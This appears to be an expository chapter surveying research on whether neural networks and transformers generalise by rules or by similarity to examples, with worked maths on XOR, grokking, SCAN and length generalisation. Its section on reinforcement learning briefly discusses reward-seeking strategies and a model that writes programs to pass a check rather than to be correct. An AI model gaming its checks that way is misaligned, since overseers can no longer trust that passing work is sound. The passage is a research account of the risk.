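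A model can also be given a rule in words, without any examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o and three open models. They chose grammatical rules that conflict with common patterns in text and collected 50 answers from each model for each rule. The answers moved in the direction the descriptions required, and some translations were exactly right, though the models differed greatly in how well they did. This is evidence against the view that language models only reproduce which words tend to occur together. It shows that models can partly follow a stated rule, which is different from working one out from examples.

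### One direction for *a* and *an*

In all these studies, researchers inferred a mechanism from a model's answers. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) instead intervened inside the model to study how it chooses between *a* and *an*. The choice depends on the sound that follows, not the spelling, so English speakers say *a university* and *an hour*. A language model never hears these words, and it processes most of them as single tokens without access to their letters.

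The English experiments used three open models with one to three billion weights. Each token's embedding is a point in a high-dimensional space, and Kim and Lee looked for a direction in it that separates tokens taking *an* from those taking *a*. They trained a simple classifier on about 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as *apple* and *banana*. They then tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *unique*, which a classifier that had learned only about first letters would get wrong. Across the three models, the classifier got 129 of 132 right. After they removed this direction from the embeddings, a new classifier could not tell the two groups apart.

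To find out whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee gave them invented tokens. They drew 500 random embeddings that were statistically similar to those of ordinary tokens. From each embedding $z$ they removed whatever lay along the direction $d$ (which has length 1), and then added back an amount $\alpha$ of their choosing:

$$\tilde{z} = z - (z \cdot d)\,d, \qquad z(\alpha) = \tilde{z} + \alpha d$$

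In two dimensions, with $d = (1, 0)$ and $z = (3, 4)$, the first step gives $(0, 4)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives $(2, 4)$ and setting it to −2 gives $(-2, 4)$. The two versions differ only along $d$.

They put the invented token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked the models for an English translation and measured the probabilities of *a* and *an* after "I saw". When $\alpha$ was at the average for words that begin with a consonant sound, the models strongly favoured *a*. As $\alpha$ rose towards the average for words that begin with a vowel sound, the preference shifted to *an*, though less strongly. Similar interventions worked for Korean, Turkish, Italian and French forms that depend on a neighbouring sound.

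The models cannot have stored an article for a token that did not exist in training, so something more general than a list of words must control the choice between "a" and "an". The choice also depends on a single property, however much the tokens differ in other ways, as it would under a rule with a condition such as "before a vowel sound". However, the published curves are averages over the 500 tokens, so they do not show how many individual tokens followed the pattern.

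In ordinary writing, a model must produce the article before the noun. Kim and Lee found that the model's internal state at that point already contained information about the coming noun. A simple mathematical map from that state ranked the right noun in the top five about 90% of the time in the later layers. When they changed the state along the direction corresponding to *d*, the model switched between *a* and *an* in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model.

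It is less certain that the direction represents sound. It may instead encode "takes *an*", because Kim and Lee labelled each token by the article that precedes it in Wikipedia, and the models had learned from text that contains *an hour* and *a university*. Another result fits this reading. When they asked the models whether an invented word begins with a vowel sound, moving its embedding along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer. Kim and Lee prefer the explanation that models use information about sound but cannot report it.

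Under either description, the result differs from the view that frequent neighbours dominate GPT-J's choices. It does not refute that view, because articles are almost perfectly regular, unlike the nouns formed from *-ive* adjectives. An exemplar model that measured distance only along this direction would make the same choices. Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" and say they do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule.

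### Learning which feature defines a new category

For articles, the models had thousands of examples to show them which property matters. Children face a harder problem when they learn the names of objects. They learn that balls are round, but also that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. A child who knows this can hear one object called a *zull* and apply the word to others of the same shape, whatever their colour. Such a generalisation about how categories work is called an *overhypothesis*. In a 2002 study by the psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds who had learned names for several categories based on shape then used shape when naming entirely new objects.

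Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, looked for the same step in small transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights. The networks learned from artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three invented adjectives give the object's shape, colour and texture. Each of the 32 kinds of object had a fixed shape, while its colour and texture varied. Across 120 training runs, which included variations on this design, the networks always preferred the correct shape word to a wrong one for the nouns they had learned. For new nouns in the main design, they were right 51–52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

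The networks could only guess in this test, because they had to choose between two shape words for a noun they had never seen, with no example of the object. A child who fully understood that names go with shapes would not know the shape of a zull either, and would also score 50%. The result is therefore not evidence for Cacioli's conclusion that there is a clear limit on what such networks learn from text.

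A follow-up experiment is more informative because it gave the networks an example. After reading one sentence that described a zull, they ranked the correct shape word 4.28 on average among the possible answers, up from 5.65. But they ranked it almost as high, at 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The networks had become more likely to repeat the shape word they had just read, without linking it to *zull* in particular.

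This failure came from untrained embeddings and had little to do with categories. The new nouns never occurred in training, so their embeddings had kept their starting values, and the nouns were almost indistinguishable inside the network. It could not attach a shape to *zull* because it could not tell *zull* from another new noun. When Cacioli replaced these embeddings with those of trained nouns, the difference between nouns returned. The same problem with untrained words kept Marcus's network from repeating *blicket*.

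Another result is better evidence that the networks had learned something too shallow. In one version of the training text, some kinds of object had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and they appeared in their own sentence pattern. When the sentence used that pattern, the networks chose the right word for these objects at least 98% of the time. When the noun was the only clue, they were right 14–24% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had apparently learned which type of word fits each sentence pattern, and chose shape words when the sentence gave no clue.

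Cacioli acknowledges that the sentences were so uniform that the networks may have had little reason to learn anything else. The small transformers tested with reversed token–role pairings did better after training with a larger vocabulary, so more varied text might have produced a different result here too. A fair test would give the networks new nouns with usable embeddings and one example of each, and check whether they expect the same shape, but not the same colour, the next time each noun appears.

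## A rule with one case hidden: when small transformers learn a rule

The clearest test of rule learning is an input for which similarity to the training examples gives a definite but wrong answer. Few of the invented adjectives given to GPT-J provided such a test, because rule models and exemplar models often predicted the same noun. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) built one from a rule with only eight cases by hiding one case from small transformers.

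### Eight cases, one of them hidden

The rule is *exclusive or* (XOR). It takes a group of bits (zeros and ones) and returns 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For three bits, this is the whole rule:

| Input | Output | Bits that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 111 | 1 (hidden) | – |

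The right answer for 111 is 1, but changing any single bit changes the answer, so the three nearest neighbours of 111 all give 0. Nosofsky's exemplar model, with the number of differing bits as the distance, therefore favours 0. The support for 1 is 3 × 0.135 = 0.406 and the support for 0 is 3 × 0.368 + 0.050 = 1.153, so the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.26.

Other ways of weighting distance don't help. If $w(d)$ is the weight of an example at distance $d$, the support for the right answer minus the support for the wrong one is

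$$3w(2) - 3w(1) - w(3)$$

This cannot be positive if near examples count at least as much as distant ones. Even if all seven examples count equally, 0 wins by four votes to three. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

The proofs depend on how the inputs are described. If each input were described only by whether its number of ones is odd, 111 and 001 would be identical, and similarity would give the right answer. Gray argues that constructing that description requires already knowing the rule, and limits the claim to similarity in the data as given.

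### How later errors reveal the answer

The transformers learned the rule from a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next four steps for random rows of 101 cells, joined end to end. Wherever a cell and its neighbours were 111, the training program ignored the prediction for that cell, so the network never received the right answer for 111.

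A short row shows how the network could still work it out. Suppose the network has learned the other seven cases but gives 0 for 111, and all the cells beyond the ends are 0:

| | Correct row | Row if the network gives 0 for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Step 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 **0** 0 1 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 **1 0 1** 1 1 |

The program ignores the error at step 1. But the network uses its own step-1 predictions as the input for step 2, where that error causes three more. In the correct row those three cells have the neighbourhoods 101, 010 and 101, which are not hidden, so the program counts these errors. Back-propagation then traces them to the prediction at step 1 and adjusts the weights to raise the output for 111.

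This works best if the network passes on probabilities. If it rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 first, a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change the next step, so the training program has to replace the true error signal with an approximation.

### How often it worked

Gray hid each of the eight entries in turn and trained ten networks for each, counting a run as a success if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cells right. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), 8 of the 80 runs had succeeded, all with one of the same two entries hidden. Gray then trained networks for 220 epochs with each of the other six entries hidden, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. For four of these entries, every run succeeded. The other two, which are 000 and 111 if Gray numbers the entries in the usual binary order, had three and four successes in ten, respectively.

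Gray ran the main controls on a second rule, which depends on five cells and combines XOR with other logical operations. Gray hid eight of the rule's 32 entries.

| Training on the second rule | Accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, passing on probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounding each prediction | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

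Always giving the most common hidden output would score 62.5%, so the networks trained on one step had learned almost nothing about the hidden entries. The number of visible entries mattered too. All ten runs still succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, but none did with 16 hidden.

With XOR, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Before that point, the network probably made too many other errors for the effects of the hidden entry to stand out.

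Gray also examined two networks that had reached 100% on the hidden entry. A simple classifier could read the XOR of the three cells from the network's internal state with 98.4% accuracy after the second layer, but with only 56.8% after the first. The networks had therefore computed the answer in the second layer. As further evidence, Gray fitted a polynomial to their outputs. With $L$, $C$ and $R$ for the left, centre and right cells, XOR can be written as

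$$L + C + R - 2LC - 2LR - 2CR + 4LCR$$

For 111 this gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. The products had large coefficients, as XOR requires. The fit was exact, but a polynomial with all eight possible terms can fit any table of eight outputs exactly, so the fit adds no evidence beyond the correct outputs.

### What the hidden entry proves

Gray concludes that transformers are not limited to interpolation, meaning prediction from similarity to training examples. The networks did give an answer that could not come from similarity to the seven visible entries. However, they had more information than those seven entries. If one three-cell rule governs every cell, only two rules fit the visible entries, and the short row in the example rules one of them out. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step of data determines none of the hidden outputs and two steps determine all of them.

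The networks therefore did not have to extend XOR from seven cases to an eighth. A lookup table with eight adjustable numbers, which cannot generalise, could in principle learn the missing entry from the same later errors. The one-step control supports this, because the transformers did not fill the gaps without later errors. Gray has shown that a transformer can learn a fact from its consequences without ever seeing it stated, which is useful but less than the paper's title suggests.

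The network can fail even when the data determine the answer. Gray reports that in some failed runs it settled on a different but consistent rule. This may be possible because the network passes probabilities from one step to the next. It could give the hidden cell a value of 0.3 and learn to treat 0.3 as a one at the next step, so that all its later predictions are right. Rounding the probabilities would prevent this. With rounding, 10 of 60 runs on a third rule still recovered entries that the three nearest neighbours would get wrong, so passing on probabilities cannot explain the successes.

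A second experiment used ordinary next-token training. Given five whole numbers, a transformer had to work out which two of seven operations connected the first four, then apply them, writing out the intermediate results. Gray held out one of the 49 pairs of operations at a time. The transformer's accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9% to 73% depending on the pair, while the best similarity method averaged 4.3%. For four pairs studied closely, accuracy fell by about two-fifths to four-fifths when the network did not write out the intermediate results.

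### Memorising first and generalising later

The sharp rise after a long delay resembles *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. The arithmetic was modular, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In one case, division modulo 97, the network learned the training half of the table within a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half.

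In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. As with XOR, the nearest training examples have the wrong answer, because a pair that differs from a new pair in only one position always has a different sum.

The network solved this by turning numbers into angles. It represented each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, called a frequency. It then combined the two numbers with a school identity:

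$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

Finally, it gave each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the number next to the right answer would still score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour −1.97. Researchers call the mechanism a Fourier circuit because Fourier analysis studies sums of waves like these.

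The network changed more gradually than its test scores did. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. The circuit then developed until about epoch 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs remained poor because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy rose only as the memorised answers faded over the next few thousand epochs. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Storing thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than the circuit does, so weight decay favours the circuit. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their network did not grok.

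The held-out pairs were drawn at random from the same table as the training pairs, so they were new only in the weaker sense. Even so, the Fourier circuit is a general procedure for addition modulo 113, which shows that ordinary training can replace stored cases with a rule.

A network may learn a rule other than the intended one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences that extend modular addition. In one, each number is the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20. From the fifth number on, a simpler rule also works: double the previous number and subtract the one four places back (20 = 2 × 11 − 2). When a shortcut became available this early, the networks learned it and struggled with the first prediction, where it does not yet work. When the researchers counted errors on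 the first prediction forty times as heavily, the networks learned the original rule.

### One network for rules and facts

Studies of grokking treat memorised cases as an obstacle, but a speaker of English needs both the rule that gives *jumped* and the memorised exception *went*. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) ask when one learner can both learn a rule and memorise exceptions, and mention the past-tense debate as an example. They use random points instead of verbs so that they can calculate the answer.

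Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a hidden list of weights $w_\star$ defines the rule. The label is

$$y = \begin{cases} \text{sign}\left(w_\star \cdot x/\sqrt{d}\right) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{(rule)} \\ +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \quad \text{(fact)} \end{cases}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a fifth of the labels are facts. Half of those agree with the rule by chance, so a tenth of all labels are exceptions to it. The learner is not told which labels are exceptions.

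The generalisation error $E_{gen}$ is the share of new inputs on which the learner departs from the rule, and the memorisation error $E_{mem}$ is the share of facts it recalls wrongly. A learner that had learned only the rule would have $E_{gen} = 0$ and $E_{mem} = 0.5$.

The main learners in the analysis are kernel methods. They predict from the sum

$$f(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, K(x, x_\nu)$$

where $K$ measures the similarity of the new input to training example $x_\nu$. This resembles Nosofsky's exemplar model, except that training sets the weight of each example. A further setting, $\lambda$, penalises complicated solutions.

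As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the nonlinear kernels that Farné and colleagues studied fit every training label, so $E_{mem} = 0$. But the rule often comes out best at some larger $\lambda$, where the learner no longer recalls the facts so well. The main result concerns the kernels that avoid this trade-off. With the usual squared-error training, many kernels can reach the lowest possible $E_{gen}$ if $\lambda$ is chosen well, but far fewer satisfy

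$$\lim_{\lambda \to 0} E_{gen}(\lambda) = \min_\lambda E_{gen}(\lambda) \quad\text{together with}\quad E_{mem} = 0$$

Such a kernel can meet both conditions because, with very many dimensions, it behaves roughly like a sum of two parts. One part varies smoothly with the input and can represent the rule. The other responds only when the input matches a stored example, so it can store a fact without affecting the answer for new inputs. In an experiment with photographs, fixed kernels still showed the trade-off, while deeper networks, which learn their own representations, largely avoided it.

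This supports the single-route account insofar as one mechanism can handle both regular and exceptional cases. But the exceptions in the model are isolated, like *go–went*, and do not form families like *cling–clung*. A learner that relies on similarity can also learn the rule, since nearby inputs usually have the same label. Gray proves that kernel methods of the same general type fail on the hidden XOR entry. Because new inputs come from the training distribution, the model does not cover verbs as strange as *ploamph*.

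### Two clocks

Whether a network learns the rule or stores the cases first also depends on the data. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained networks to generate black-and-white images of 36 pixels. They divided the pixels into groups and applied a form of the XOR rule, in which every group must have an even number of pixels of one colour. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn. Most of the networks were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step.

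The first "clock" is the training step at which over 90% of the generated images obey the rule, and the second is the step at which over 10% are exact copies of training images. Wang and colleagues call the period between these steps the innovation window, when most images are valid and new.

The first clock depended mainly on the rule. Networks learned it after about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They never learned it for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The second clock hardly depended on the rule but increased with the number of training images, $N$:

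$$\tau_{mem} \approx 35\,N^{1.14}$$

The network starts to memorise its training images after about 95,000 steps with 1,024 images and after about 460,000 with 4,096, so more images give it more time to find the rule first. For groups of six, networks memorised first with 1,024 or 2,048 images but learned the rule with 4,096 or more. Larger networks both learned the rule and memorised sooner, so increasing the size did not reliably lengthen the gap between the two.

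"Learning the rule" means less here than in Gray's experiment. There are only four valid groups of three, and all of them occur many times in training. A network could list these four and put one in each of the twelve places, which gives nearly 17 million valid images. Wang and colleagues found that the networks did roughly this, since almost all the valid groups they generated had occurred in training. The new images combined familiar groups in new ways, and no network showed that it could complete a group it had never seen.

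This may also explain why the order is the reverse of grokking. Each valid group occurs thousands of times in the training images, while each whole image occurs only once, so the groups are easier to learn. In modular addition, all training pairs occur equally often, and the network takes a long time to build the general circuit. The image networks also had no weight decay to remove what they had memorised.

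### Variety in the training data

The same competition arises when a network must learn from its prompt. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a *Markov chain*, a table that gives the probability of each possible next symbol based only on the current one. They drew $K$ tables at random before training and used only those.

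A network can predict the next symbol well in two ways. It can store all $K$ tables in its weights, work out which one produced the sequence and look up the answer. It can also use an induction head to count which symbols have followed the current one so far. Only counting works on a sequence from a new table.

Gibson and colleagues describe two thresholds for $K$. Below the first, the network memorises the tables. Above it, the network first learns to count, because memorising takes longer when there are more tables, while learning to count does not. Between the thresholds, the network later switches to the memorised tables and can no longer handle new ones. The time before this switch grows roughly as $1/(K_2^* - K)^2$, where $K_2^*$ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to that threshold makes the network keep counting for about four times as long. Above the second threshold,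 it seems to keep counting indefinitely, apparently because it cannot reliably store so many tables.

Variety in the training data therefore favours the general solution, because it makes memorisation slower and eventually impossible. A larger vocabulary had a similar effect on the small transformers tested with reversed token–role pairings.

However, training examples can be more varied without following more rules. Long, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Internalized Experience*, separated the two using a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on records of actions in simple invented worlds, then asked it which actions were allowed in situations that were not in the training data. They kept the number of training steps the same in every comparison.

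| Change in the training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 1,600 different starting situations | 39.0% | 61.8% |
| From 5 to 20 types of action | 88.1% | 65.1% |

With more situations, the model saw each one less often but learned the rules better. Accuracy also rose in 12 of 13 standard planning problems. With more types of action, it had more rules to learn in the same time and learned them less well. Even for the original five types, its accuracy at predicting the result fell from 98.7% to 47.7%. Chen and colleagues likewise found that none of their transformers could learn four rules at once when the models had to infer from the sequence which rule applied. One succeeded when the researchers introduced the rules gradually.

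Long and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so their results don't show whether the model had replaced stored cases with a rule. Their test situations also followed the same rules as the training situations, with the same kinds of objects. But the results show that a model can learn more from many different examples than from a few repeated ones.

### Information in the weights and information in the prompt

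Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind asked in 2022 whether transformers use their weights and their prompts in the same way. They used a test from psychology in which the two kinds of generalisation give different answers. In a simplified version, a learner sees that a round red object and a round blue one are each called a *dax*, and a square red one is called a *fep*. The learner must then name a square blue object.

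Shape alone explains all three examples, so a learner that prefers simple rules will call the square blue object a *fep*. A learner that goes by overall similarity will lean towards *dax*, because the object is as close to the round blue *dax* as to the square red *fep*, and the third example is another *dax*. Nosofsky's formula gives *fep* a probability of about 0.42.

Transformers trained on artificial data gave mostly rule-like answers when they had learned the examples during training, but mostly exemplar-like answers when the same kind of examples appeared only in the prompt. Language models trained on ordinary text used even the prompt in a fairly rule-like way, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suspected that this comes from the structure of language, in which a few features often determine the answer. They found that small transformers also used the prompt in a more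 rule-like way after training on data with that structure.

Later work has made the division between weights and prompts less clear. Yang and colleagues found attention heads in language models that apply an ABA pattern from the prompt to arbitrary tokens, which is a rule-like use of context. Gibson and colleagues found that transformers of the same design used the prompt either to count or to pick out a memorised table, depending on how varied their training had been. GPT-J's choices between *-ity* and *-ness* came from its weights, yet they depended on how often particular nouns had occurred in its training data.

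In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, compared the two sources in large language models by giving the models the same new information either in the prompt or through further training. In many of the tests, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, for example when a question reversed the direction of a statement in that information. This is roughly the opposite of what the 2022 result on artificial data would suggest, although the tasks were different. The contrast that Chan and colleagues found therefore seems to hold for certain transformers and training data rather than for transformers in general.

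### Which strategies spread in reinforcement learning

Large language models also go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries a task, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model receives no correct answer to copy, so training can reinforce any of several strategies that earn the same reward.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this competition that resembles those biologists use for competing populations. Leaving out random noise and a correction factor, the change in the probability $\pi_i$ of response $i$ is

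$$\Delta\pi_i \approx \eta\,\pi_i \sum_j \pi_j\, K_{ij}\, A_j$$

Here $A_j$ is how far response $j$ scored above average, $K_{ij}$ is how strongly training on response $j$ also affects response $i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The two responses may belong to different tasks, so a strategy that works on many tasks gains from training on all of them, while a specialised strategy gains mostly from its own task. Training on other tasks can even make a specialised strategy less likely when it is correct.

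Suppose training covers 100 equally common tasks. A trick that works on one of them succeeds in 1% of the training, whereas a strategy that works on all of them can succeed throughout, so it can take over even if it starts out rare. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model where the general strategy is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what will be rewarded and doing it. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

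In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. They tested it on several training setups, but it is still uncertain whether it applies to the largest models.

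If the prediction is right, variety does not necessarily favour the rule the designers had in mind. A model trained to write correct programs on a wide range of tasks might learn to program well, or to write programs that pass the check. Both strategies work across the training tasks, and they lead to different results only on a task where the check accepts a wrong answer.

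## Longer inputs and new combinations of known parts

An input can lie outside the training distribution even when every part of it is familiar. It may combine known parts in a new way, as *jump twice* does for a network trained only on *jump*, *run* and *run twice*. It may also be longer than any input in training, like a thirty-digit sum for a network trained only to add short numbers.

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from the systematicity of human thought that neural networks were not plausible models of the mind. A network that only associates inputs with outputs might learn *run twice* but never manage *jump twice*. Opponents replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that better-designed networks could be more systematic.

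### Withholding *jump*

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, a toy language of 20,910 commands made from thirteen words. Each command translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. The language has no exceptions, so they could withhold exactly the commands they wanted from training. They tested 180 variants of the recurrent encoder–decoder, the general design that Kirov and Cotterell used for English verbs.

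| Commands withheld from training | Best average score on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random commands were new only in the weaker sense. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" did not occur in training, but each half occurred in 83 other commands. For the last test, the networks learned that "jump" alone means JUMP, and this pair made up a tenth of their training. They also learned "run", "walk" and "look" in every combination, but they still could not carry out "jump twice".

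Marcus's argument about inactive units does not explain this failure, because the unit for "jump" was active thousands of times. The success with "turn left" suggests a better explanation. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many sequences, whereas JUMP only occurred alone. Lake and Baroni compared one network's representations of different commands on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but "jump" scored only 0.15 with its closest match, "run". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) concludes that the network could not rely on similarity because it had not learned that the new verb was similar to the old ones. This fits *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), which describes such networks as generalising in a "fuzzy, similarity-based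 way".

The original training data arguably gave no sign that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump". The best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right after training on eight of them, 77.8% after sixteen and 88.4% after thirty-two. Accuracy rose gradually, whereas a rule should apply to every combination once the learner knows that "jump" is a verb. Even the success with "turn left" had odd exceptions. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

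Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task, in which a network had to recover the command from the actions. The 2017 experiments also lacked a human comparison. Lake and Baroni only suspected that people would find "jump twice" easy, and English speakers already know what *jump* means.

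### A network that practises on changing languages

An ordinary transformer, a newer design, still got 99% of the "jump" combinations wrong when trained on SCAN in the ordinary way. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept the transformer and changed its training. They gave it 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word might stand for a red circle in one task and mean "repeat three times" in another. Each prompt contained worked examples followed by a new instruction. Because the meanings kept changing, storing them in the weights was no use, and the network could do well only by working them out from the examples and combining them.

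Lake and Baroni then gave both the network and 25 people a grammar that the network had not seen before. In this language, *dax* means a red circle, *wif* a green one and *lug* a blue one. *Dax fep* means three red circles, *wif blicket dax* means green, red, green, and *dax kiki lug* means blue, red, because *kiki* swaps the parts on either side of it. Anyone who understands these rules can work out that *wif blicket dax kiki lug* means blue, green, red, green.

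People gave the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make typical human mistakes at about the human rate, which makes the close match less impressive. The stronger evidence is that the best of ten trained networks got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer. A standard network can therefore learn to combine new words systematically without any added components for handling rules.

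The method also worked on SCAN. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words of the same type from task to task, so that "walk" might mean JUMP in one and LOOK in another. The error rate on "jump" combinations fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. But by choosing these training tasks, they supplied the knowledge that one verb can be used wherever another can, which the 2017 networks had failed to learn from their data.

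The same network got every command wrong when the action sequence was longer than those in training. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when the new task resembles the training tasks, even if the test item does not resemble the examples given for that task. The network learns from a distribution of tasks instead of sentences, and it still struggles outside that distribution. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success within such a distribution. After practice on many tasks, a network handled pairings of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, it also did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

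### Why short sums do not teach long ones

Addition shows why length is difficult. To add 381 and 619 on paper, you start on the right:

1. 1 + 9 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1.
2. 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1.
3. 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1, which gives 1000.

The sum of 381 and 618 is 999, but the sum of 381 and 619 is 1000, so raising the last digit by one changes the whole answer. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it would have to work out every carry before writing the first digit.

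Networks trained on short sums have often failed on slightly longer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain amount, more training data made little difference.

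Longer inputs are difficult partly because they put tokens at new positions and at new distances from each other. If a transformer learns a separate code for each position, the codes for positions beyond its training examples keep their random starting values. Researchers can avoid this by placing short examples at random points in a longer window, but a network doing addition must still find the right digits to add. In 381+619, each digit of the first number is four places before the digit it is added to. With two ten-digit numbers, the distance is eleven places, so an attention head that has learned to look four places away will find the wrong digit.

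The network may also learn a shortcut. An incoming carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens for one random pair in ten. A network that looks at just the four columns to the right can therefore work out the incoming carry in all but about one case in ten thousand, so it gains almost nothing from learning the full procedure when it trains on random sums. Random test sums of any length will also rarely expose the shortcut, but a sum in which one carry passes through fifty columns in a row will.

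### Short programs for transformers

Transformers can generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They wrote solutions in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. RASP-L programs cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

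Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to exclude any shorter program that works only on the training inputs. They tested this on seven tasks, including these:

| Task | Short program known? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
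| Copying a list of different symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying a list of two repeated symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition | No | No better than chance with five or more extra digits |
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | No | No better than chance with five or more extra bits |

The two copying tasks differ because an induction head can copy a list such as *a c d b*, in which each symbol occurs only once. In a list such as *a b a a b*, *a* is sometimes followed by *b* and sometimes by *a*, so an earlier *a* does not determine which symbol to copy next. To copy this list, the network would have to track its exact position in it.

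Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues resembles Marcus's test with even and odd numbers. A transformer was trained to detect whether twenty bits were all ones. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the first fifteen were enough to determine the answer. The transformer still answered correctly every time when tested with a 0 among the last five. A RASP-L program that searches the whole input for a zero takes one line, which is shorter than a program that ignores the last five bits. Unlike Marcus's networks, a transformer can apply the same search at every position, so the simplest solution to this task was also the one that generalised.

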